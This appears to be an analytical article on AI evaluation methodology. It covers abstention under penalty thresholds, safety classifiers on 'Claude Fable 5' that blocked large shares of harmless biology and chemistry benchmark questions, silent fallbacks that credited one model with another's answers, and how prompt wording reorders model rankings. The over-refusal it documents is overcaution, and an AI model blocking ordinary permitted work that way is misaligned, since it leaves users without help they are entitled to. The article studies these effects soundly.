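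In the most extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a plain gamble, with no question to solve, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently work out that they should refuse, but they mostly failed to do so when they also had a hard question to answer.

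It helped more to use separate prompts in which the model first answered, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer. At a penalty of 8, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than always refusing. In the low-threshold settings, splitting the prompts lowered scores, apparently because the models declined too often. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in those settings.

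### Wording matters more than the threshold

Wu and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of the gamble to calculate a refusal rate, and averaged their main results over three wordings of each prompt, but neither step was meant to compare wordings. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares them using 12 versions of small open models (three to eight billion parameters) and 500 short factual questions. Every prompt in the table states a threshold of 75%, except the one that only gives the model permission to abstain.

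| Wording | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
| The rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| First paraphrase | 35% |
| Second paraphrase | 10% |
| The rule with a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule, with replies limited to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The two paraphrases state the same rule but differ by 25 points. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 5.5 points under the original wording and by 0.8 points when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, although the higher threshold should have made the models abstain more. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the stated rule.

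The models also missed out on points by abstaining on nearly every question. At a threshold of 50%, models given the "I abstain" prompt answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. Moon also had each model answer every question and then judge whether its own answer was correct. Moon used the correct answers to convert those judgements into probabilities and kept only answers above 50%, which left answers to 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. This earned more points, but the method needs questions with known answers, and it did worse at a threshold of 75% when those questions came from an easier dataset.

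Asking for a short reply can make a model abstain less often. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to abstain according to a stated threshold, and with the threshold at 75% it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised that to at least 93%. Several StorySim templates also ask for short answers, and those requests may have suppressed abstentions even though they don't mention abstaining.

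Larger models seem to respond better to the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon's summary, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still answered so many questions wrongly that always abstaining would have scored higher.

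### When an assurance is legitimate

If testers tell a model that every question is answerable, this has to be true of the whole test, as it is in StorySim. Testers who say the same about a scraped dataset should first check it for questions with missing text, missing figures or no correct option.

The assurance must also suit what the test measures. If the aim is to find out what a model can work out, and wrong answers carry no penalty, the assurance just rules out a reply that would always be wrong. In that case, testers should give it to every model in the comparison and report scores with and without it. But if wrong answers are penalized, the same sentence may push the model to answer when it is too unsure for a guess to raise its expected score.

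Telling a model that every question has an answer can mislead it in a test of knowledge, even when the statement is true. Every SimpleQA question has one correct answer, but the model may not be able to produce it. In StorySim, the assurance indicates that the story contains enough information, which can help the model interpret the question. In SimpleQA, it would add nothing useful and would mainly turn accurate "I don't know" responses into guesses.

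Assuring a model that every question has an answer makes its score misleading on any benchmark where "it is impossible to tell" is sometimes right. On AbstentionBench, the assurance would be false for the unanswerable questions, and a model would lose points for following instructions if it believed the assurance. On a multiple-choice test with a "not enough information" option, the assurance would reveal that this option is always wrong. A score obtained this way also poorly predicts how a model will behave with real users, who can't promise that their questions have answers.

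A tester can run a separate set of unanswerable questions with and without the assurance that every question has a correct answer, to see how many correct abstentions it suppresses. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) creates such questions by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions. It lets the model abstain but still offers four points for a correct answer, so that the prompt doesn't reveal the change. The tester should keep these questions out of the main score, because the assurance is false for them.

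## Claude Fable 5 and the questions its filters blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Most of its non-answers came from safety filters around the model, whereas most of the non-answers discussed so far were the models' own replies that they couldn't tell. The filters blocked so many science questions that Fable 5 scored either 93% or 56% on GPQA Diamond, depending on how the tester counted the blocked questions.

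### What happened to a flagged question

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with all its filters in place. It released the same underlying model with some filters lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of partners, mainly organisations that defend important software. The filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's replies to train another). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also lists the development of frontier language models.

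Anthropic made the filters broad so it could release the model sooner. The filters covered most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some benchmarks contain far more science than an average session, so people running them triggered the filters much more often.

When a filter flagged a request, the result depended on how the request had reached Fable 5. In the web and phone apps, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the app told the user. In the Messages API, the interface for developers' software, the request failed and returned a reason, unless the developer had switched on a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 also took over automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a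 separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the log could easily credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on eight medical benchmarks through the API and logged 1,945 refusals, none of which Opus 4.8 had answered. This is expected, because the API has no fallback to Opus 4.8 by default, but they took it as a sign that the fallback wasn't working as Anthropic had described.

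### Scores with and without the second model

Testers had to choose between the counting rules set out at the start, and they didn't all choose the same one. The table gives Fable 5's scores from June 2026.

| Tester and benchmark | Opus 4.8's answers included | Refusals counted as wrong | Share passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9 | – | about 8% |
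| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | 53% | – | 9% |
| Vals AI, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | about 15% (calculated below) |

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and kept the fallback on. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks. Most fallbacks were on science questions.

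Published figures show that the fallback had little effect on Fable 5's 53% score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult academic questions. Fable 5 answered 91% of the questions itself, and Opus 4.8 answered the rest. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was between 48% ((53 − 9)/91), if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and 58% (53/91), if it got them all wrong. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole benchmark. If it did equally well on the fallback questions, Fable 5's accuracy on its own questions was about 54%, almost the same as the published score.

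Vals AI also ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks done by typing commands), GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's second set of scores, in which every refusal counts as a failure. Counting refusals this way lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index by only 0.22 points, but it lowered the model's GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points and moved it from second place to 94th on that benchmark.

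In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 152 public tasks taken from professionals' past projects. Fable 5 in Claude Code completed 22.0% of them, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score was 22.8% on tasks it handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters brought in Opus 4.8.

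The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but this doesn't fit its other figures. If d is the share of tasks that involved Opus 4.8, then

22.8 × (1 − d) + 17.6 × d = 22.0

which makes d about 15%, or some 23 tasks. The 35% may come from a different set of tasks or count something else. With only 23 tasks, the difference between 17.6% and 22.8% is about one task, so it is very weak evidence that switching models lowered the score. The 23 tasks may also have been harder than the rest. A better check would be to run Opus 4.8 alone on the same ones.

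GPT-5.5's lead over Fable 5 is just as fragile. It amounts to three tasks, and GPT-5.5's own score ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, GPT-5.5 still led, 23.8% to 22.8%.

Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 only on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. This comparison left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 tasks, less than 3% of the total, counted as zero for Fable 5, its average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it averaged more than about 32 points on them.

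### What the GPQA scores imply

Vals AI's two GPQA scores don't say how many questions the filters blocked, but they limit it to a narrow range. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself. With the fallback, the two models together answered 93.18% correctly. The difference is the share that only Opus 4.8 got right:

93.18% − 55.56% = 37.62%

Opus 4.8 received only the questions that the filters blocked, so the refused share r must be at least 37.62%. It can't be more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56%. Fable 5's accuracy when answered is 55.56/(100 − r), which gives these limits:

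| Refused share | Fable 5's accuracy when answered | Opus 4.8's accuracy on refused questions |
|---|---|---|
| 37.62% (lowest possible) | 55.56/62.38 = 89.1% | 100% |
| 44.44% (highest possible) | 55.56/55.56 = 100% | 37.62/44.44 = 84.7% |

Together, the two models got 6.82% of the questions wrong. The top row shows the case where Fable 5 made all of those errors, and the bottom row shows the case where Opus 4.8 did. Neither is likely. If both models made mistakes at the same rate, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions and each model got 93.2% of its share right.

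The calculation assumes that both scores come from the same run, counted in two ways, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. If they came from separate runs, random variation would make the limits slightly less exact, but the refused share still could not be anywhere near 5%.

So the 55.56% score is almost useless as a measure of how well Fable 5 reasons about science. It got 89% to 100% of the questions it answered right, but that range isn't an estimate of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond as a whole. The filters covered biology and chemistry, so the questions that got through were probably mostly physics, and Fable 5 may be better or worse at physics than at the other subjects. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives Anthropic's own GPQA Diamond figure as 94%, which is consistent with the range.

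If a tester publishes the number of fallbacks, readers can calculate exact success rates instead of upper and lower limits. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives this number for the next version, released on 1 September. On SRE Bench, a test of keeping software services running, the filters triggered a fallback to another model on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with the fallback results included and 10.69% (28 tasks) when every task with a fallback counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, while runs with a fallback succeeded on 32 of 195, or 16%. The blocked tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much better Fable 5.1 is than the fallback models.

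### Comparing models on the same questions

Leaving out refused questions is fair only if the tester does so for every model. But Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions, and concluded that Fable 5 met or exceeded every other model on every benchmark.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the filters blocked 222 questions. Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% with refusals excluded. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the full set. According to the paper, Fable 5 missed 215 questions that all three comparison models got right. Fable 5 gave 36 wrong answers, so at least 179 of those 215 must have been refusals.

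GPT-5 got about 1,222 MedQA questions right in total, including between 179 and 222 that Fable 5 refused. On the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered, GPT-5 therefore got between 1,000 and 1,043 right, or 95.1% to 99.2%. Fable 5 got 96.6% of the same questions right, so it could be slightly ahead of GPT-5 or well behind it. The refusals explain Fable 5's low raw score on MedQA, but they don't show that it was the best model.

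In two of the paper's other results, Fable 5 outscored GPT-5 however refusals are counted. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist exam questions, Fable 5 scored 57.7% with refusals counted as wrong, against 54.6% for GPT-5. On the version with medical images, it answered 368 of 400 questions and got 80.2% of those right, which is about 74% of all 400. GPT-5 scored 67.2%.

### Triggers in the question's subject

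Whether the filters blocked a question depended largely on its subject. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the exam's basic-science part, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. These figures imply that the filters blocked about 30% of basic-science questions and only 3% of the more clinical ones. On RareBench, where the model diagnoses rare diseases from lists of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues found it hard to reconcile such refusals with Anthropic's example of a dangerous request, which involved designing viruses. However, Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.

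An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a small test of the same kind. The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects, and Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

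The test is too small to support much on its own. The difference between biology and virology could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.10), and zero blocks in 15 questions is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 22%. However, the general pattern fits the larger studies.

For cybersecurity, the type of task may have mattered more than the topic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) gave the model 200 real-world vulnerability-fixing tasks in the week of its release, and it scored 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for security. Unless Opus 4.8 handled some of the tasks, the filters can't have blocked more than about 40% of them. Testers therefore can't reliably predict the share of questions refused from a benchmark's subject.

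### Triggers around the question

The filters scan more than the benchmark question, so the instructions around it, files an agent opens or the model's own reply may also trigger them. Okonkwo and colleagues found signs of blocking at two stages. Of 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 were empty, which suggests a filter blocked those requests before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, so a filter probably blocked the reply after the model had started writing.

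To test whether the prompt had caused the refusals on RareBench, the 1,115 refused cases were sent again with more neutral instructions. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%). The main cause was evidently the subject of the cases, and rewording the prompt prevented few refusals.

The 104 cases that now got an answer are harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't repeat the original prompt. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The original prompt got past the filters in only 0.6% of cases, so repeating it should have produced about seven answers. But Anthropic could have adjusted the filters between the two runs, and only repeating the original prompt during the second run would rule that out.

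The paper also seems to mislabel one of its results. It attributes the refusal rates for RareBench's four source collections, which range from 48.8% to 99.7%, to the original prompt. Multiplying each rate by its collection's number of cases gives a total of 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, exactly the totals for the neutral prompt used in the second run. The differences between collections may be real, but they apply to the neutral prompt.

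Questions unrelated to biology or hacking would give a cleaner test, because a dangerous subject couldn't explain any refusals. Ozelim and Zenil (2026) used such questions in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. Their prompts showed what a hidden program did to some strings of zeros and ones, and the model had to predict the next output. They tested Opus 4.8 alone, Fable 5 alone and Fable 5 with the fallback as three separate entries. But they counted refusals and failed deliveries together, as 1,269 empty replies across 42 runs of many companies' models, so the total doesn't show how many questions Fable 5's filters blocked.

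### Refusals in two harnesses

LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, found the largest reported effect of a prompt's surroundings when it tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. It ran 10,552 attempts at tasks in biology, drug development and biosecurity. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark that LatchBio ran in both harnesses.

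An agent harness supplies the model's general instructions and tools and runs its commands, so it affects nearly all the text around the task. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these late refusals, it had opened a file in a format used for biological data. A harness that shows the model more of a file or leads it to take more steps gives the filters more text that could trigger them.

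LatchBio doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts per harness, but a gap of 32.5 points is probably not due to chance. With 50 independent tasks in each harness, it would be almost four standard errors. Repeated attempts at the same task would provide less evidence than separate tasks. SpatialBench-Verified has the largest gap of the benchmarks, so the typical effect must be smaller.

A bigger worry is that Claude Code could automatically pass a flagged request to another model, and LatchBio doesn't say whether it turned this fallback off or searched the logs for it. If an Opus model answered some of the questions that Fable 5.1 refused in Claude Code, the 16.8% figure is too low. However, the unsigned MMLU test, which also used Claude Code, in June, received error messages instead of substitute answers, so the behaviour evidently depended on the version or the settings.

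The pattern reversed with Claude Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic released in the summer. Claude Code had more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so neither harness consistently causes more refusals. The two models' filters may react to different things. Hidden fallbacks could also explain the reversal. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, so Claude Code would have had fewer refusals to hide.

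LatchBio's result is good evidence that refusal rates depend on both the model and the harness, but it doesn't show which part of the harness matters. To find out, a tester could run the same tasks in both harnesses on the same day with every fallback off, and record whether each block came before or after the first command. Adding mathematics tasks would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the harness. If a harness also produced refusals on those tasks, its own text would be the likely cause. If refusals differed between harnesses only on biology tasks, the harness would be affecting how the filters classified the biology.

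### The same model name under different filters

Anthropic changed the filters several times in the three months after the release, and each change could move a benchmark score even if the underlying model stayed the same.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Release of Fable 5, with most biology and chemistry requests blocked |
| 11 June | Revised system card: requests about building frontier language models now fall back to an Opus model |
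| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access after the US government imposes export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity filter |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter, with Opus 5 now the fallback |
| 1 September | Release of Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the July filter targeted a technique Amazon researchers had found for bypassing the earlier one. Anthropic warned that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

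Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares results from before and after Fable 5's return. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, the model's score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involve connecting systems, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve finding faults from a running system's records. Its overall score dropped by more than ten points to 54.8%, which was still the highest. On APEX-Agents, which tests other professional work, its score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

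A filter that interrupts debugging would produce this pattern, and Anthropic had predicted this. Mercor says the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which sounds more like a loss of skill. The number of refusals in each run would show which explanation is right. If the model did as well as before on the tasks that weren't blocked, the filter caused the drop.

The August change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 now handles most everyday health questions and biology lessons, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

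If the refused share of GPQA Diamond also fell by 85%, from about 40% to 6%, Fable 5's score with refusals counted as wrong would rise from 56% to about 88%. The rise could be much smaller, because the update concerned biology and GPQA also contains a lot of chemistry. The score with fallback could change too, since Opus 5 may do better than Opus 4.8 on the questions still blocked.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers on top, an arrangement it shares with Fable 5. In Vals AI's tests, counting fallbacks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.0% to 79.0% and its score on the Vals Index by one point. Vals AI says the effect was largest on SRE Bench, at 12.2 points. If that comparison covers all the benchmarks, the gap on GPQA must have shrunk to less than a third of the 37.6 points in June.

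Other reports on Fable 5.1 vary with the type of work tested. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) notes that the model "does security work now" and solved 58 of 63 web-programming runs. In LatchBio's tests, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark and refused every long biology task. Both results are consistent with a filter that had become narrower in some areas but still blocked professional biology.

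Claude Fable 5.2 has since succeeded Fable 5.1. Nobody seems to have published scores for it with fallbacks counted both ways, and figures for earlier versions can't be used instead. A score for any of these models should be reported with the date of the run, the harness, the fallback model, the benchmark version and, if the provider gives one, the filter version. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives it 60 on the same index later in the summer. The two scores aren't comparable because the index had gone from ten tests to nine.

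### Scoring the model or the product

Researchers who want to know how well AI systems can reason have good grounds to score the underlying model. Its abilities don't change when a company adjusts a filter, so its scores are easier to compare over time. These scores also matter for safety, because Mythos users have access to some of the abilities that Fable 5's filters block, and an attacker who defeated the filters would too. In its system card, Anthropic tests Mythos 5 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5 to measure what the public gets.

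Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so most independent evaluators had to work with Fable 5, and some couldn't do that either. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 in June because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions.

Customers need a score that includes the effect of the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters describes a version the public can't use, and that testers should report how much of a model's ability its users receive. For someone who called the API without a fallback in June, a blocked question was a real failure, and 55.56% was an accurate score for GPQA Diamond. Turning on the fallback would have raised the score to 93.18%.

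Neither number predicts what a particular customer will experience, because the filters block some kinds of work more than others. They might block one in fifty of a programmer's requests and nearly all of a drug researcher's. The filters blocked around 40% of GPQA Diamond questions but triggered in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions, so counting refusals as wrong on that benchmark would make Fable 5 look much less useful to most people than it was.

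The strongest objection to the blended score is that a table listing 93.18% under "Claude Fable 5" credits that model with at least 37 points that came from Opus 4.8's answers. Artificial Analysis avoided this in its announcement by naming Opus 4.8 as the fallback next to the result. That is enough for a customer who plans to use the same setup. A comparison of reasoning should also report the share of questions refused and every model's accuracy on the questions that all of them answered. If the filters removed most of the biology and chemistry questions, the tester should also say that the comparison mainly covers physics.

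## Whether model rankings survive a change of prompt

Most published comparisons test every model with the same prompt. Using a different prompt may change the ranking, because a change that helps one model may hurt another, as Sclar and colleagues found with prompt layouts. Evaluators have known this for several years but still disagree about whether models should share a prompt.

### Two hundred versions of one instruction

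Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and question. Sixteen of the models were small open ones, such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, with at most 15 billion parameters. The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on the other four, which were early OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5. The tasks came from LMENTRY, which has simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and from BIG-bench Lite and BIG-bench Hard, which are selections from a large, varied collection.

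GPT-3.5 wrote new instructions for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard by rephrasing an existing instruction, by describing the task and then writing instructions for it, or by doing similar work in three separate steps. A member of the team read every paraphrase and accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY, leaving about 240 instructions per task, and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, leaving about 175. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions per task that people had written after the models were trained, so the models couldn't have seen them before.

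To measure how far the instructions agreed on the order of the models, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. If models A, B and C rank in the orders ABC, ACB and BAC under three instructions, their rank sums are 4, 6 and 8, so W is 12 × 8/(9 × 24), or 0.44.

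Kendall's W, which measures how closely the model rankings from different instructions agree (1 means they are identical), ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard and from 0.32 to 0.91 on BIG-bench Lite. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. This is the worst case, because those two instructions agreed least out of about 15,000 possible pairs.

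Some of the movement probably came from scoring, as Hua and colleagues later argued about prompt sensitivity in general. One LMENTRY task asks which of two words rhymes with a third. Replacing a comma with a colon in the question raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. As on StrategyQA, a score so far below chance suggests that the scoring script rejected many replies. Rankings also agreed better on BIG-bench Hard, where the researchers had added an example of the required answer format to every prompt. The tasks and models differed too, so this is only weak evidence that scoring affected the rankings.

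### Best, average and reliable performance

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three measures for different users. The first is a model's highest score under any instruction, for developers who will build one application and can tune its prompt. They advise checking the winning instruction on new questions. The second is the average over all instructions, which they think should be standard when a company presents a new model. The third, for products that handle many kinds of request, combines the two:

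combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On the rhyming task, Falcon-7B tied for first place by best score, at 0.74, but its average was 0.17, far below the 0.50 that guessing would earn. Its combined score, which is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between best and average, is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57. If rejected replies caused most of Falcon's low average, the average and the combined score mainly penalised it for its answer format.

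On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by best or average score across paraphrases. The OpenAI models scored higher with the original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of these models, the average advantage was 21 points.

Including the paraphrases that had failed a manual check left the model rankings almost unchanged on all but one task, so testers may be able to skip that check, which is the most laborious step.

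### Optimised prompts on HELM

The models in that study are outdated, and few people would now use them for reasoning. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness. Four were medical, and the other three were general benchmarks: GPQA, the GSM8K word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question.

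HELM's fixed prompt asked for an answer without written reasoning. The researchers compared it with four prompts from DSPy, a tool that builds prompts from labelled fields and can tune them automatically:

1. The first kept HELM's instruction and changed only the layout.
2. The second added a field for reasoning before the answer.
3. The third also added up to three solved examples. The software ran the model on training questions, kept correct replies with their reasoning, and tried random sets of them on separate validation questions.
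4. The fourth searched over instructions as well as examples, with a language model proposing the instructions. One of them cast the model as a medical expert in a busy emergency room, with a patient's life at stake.

The software never used the test questions in its search. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
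|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| DSPy layout only | 65.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| With a reasoning field | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| With optimised examples | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 73.1% |
| With optimised examples and instructions | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 73.1% |

Adding a reasoning field produced nearly all of the gain. It raised the four models' average score from 64.5% with HELM's prompt to 68.5%, and the optimisers added only 0.1 points more. The optimised prompts were also about 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's, while the reasoning field alone added 164.

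The four models in this table rank in the same order in every row. Rankings changed only on individual benchmarks, and Aali and colleagues count three reversals when each model gets its best prompt.

| Benchmark | HELM's fixed prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1%, Claude 76.3% | Claude 80.6%, o3-mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 84.2% |
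| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini 34.0%, Claude 21.0% | Claude 35.3%, o3-mini 34.7% |

The three reversals are less clear-cut than they look. On MMLU-Pro, both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's final lead is solid, but Gemini's earlier lead may have been due to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, the important change is that o3-mini lost its 13-point lead, leaving the models nearly tied.

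That lead probably came from the ban on written reasoning. As a reasoning model, o3-mini could still do the calculation step by step, while Claude mostly had to answer at once. When written reasoning was allowed, Claude gained 14.3 points and o3-mini gained 0.7.

Reasoning also made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4o averaged 19.9% over three prompts without reasoning and 26.8% over three matching prompts with it, while the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points. For the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 8.7% to 21.7% and the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 1.0 points. With only three prompts per group, these standard deviations are rough estimates.

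Each model's "best" score is slightly too high because it is the highest of five prompts' results on the test questions. If the five prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best GPQA score would exceed the true one by about 2.7 points on average. The actual excess is smaller because all five prompts were tested on the same questions. But replies had to stay under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the models' best possible scores could be well above the published ones.

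The revised paper, retitled *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, covers six models. It reports a larger average gain, 6%, and ranking changes on five of the seven benchmarks. Qwen3-4B, one of the added models, gained the most.

### One prompt, the best prompt or an average

These studies leave a tester with three defensible policies. Each answers a different question about the models.

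Giving every model the same prompt shows which one does best under that prompt. HELM's creators, whom Aali and colleagues quote, chose simple prompts to steer developers "towards generic language interfaces" that need no "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that needs special wording has a defect, and the score should reflect it. Using one prompt also takes few resources and is easy to repeat. However, the shared prompt may happen to suit one of the models, or may rule out reasoning for some of them, as HELM's did.

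Giving each model its best prompt shows how well each can do with a tuned prompt. Aali and colleagues argue that testers risk underrating a model if they don't estimate this ceiling. But the estimate depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for a better prompt. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, proposes that comparisons of models on GSM8K specify the program and tuning strategy used. Otherwise, a company could raise its model's rank by running a longer search. Aali and colleagues warn of such gaming and suggest that testers report their search budgets.

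A model's average score over many prompts estimates how well it will do with a reasonable prompt that nobody has tuned for it. Mizrahi and colleagues favour this average for evaluating new models because a single lucky or unlucky instruction has little effect on it. The average still depends on which prompts are included. Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 are probably tidier than the prompts users write, and a set with many strict answer formats would favour models that follow formats well.

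In the following invented example, every policy picks a different winner. Prompt 1 is the benchmark's official prompt.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 74 | 62 |
| Y | 60 | 82 | 50 | 48 | 82 | 60 |
| Z | 70 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

X scores highest under the official prompt, Y under each model's best prompt, and Z on average across prompts. Y is the best choice for a company that will run one fixed prompt millions of times, provided its score of 82 holds on new questions. Z is the best choice for a company whose customers write their own prompts. X is the best choice only for someone whose prompts resemble the official one.

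### Two setups for the same games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026, but only with a "provider adapter". In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

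The choice of setup also reverses a ranking. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, nearly nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. That table doesn't label the setups, but 97.72% can't be the score from the standard setup. GPT-6.2's lead in the table is small, and both scores are so close to the maximum that the games hardly distinguish the models.

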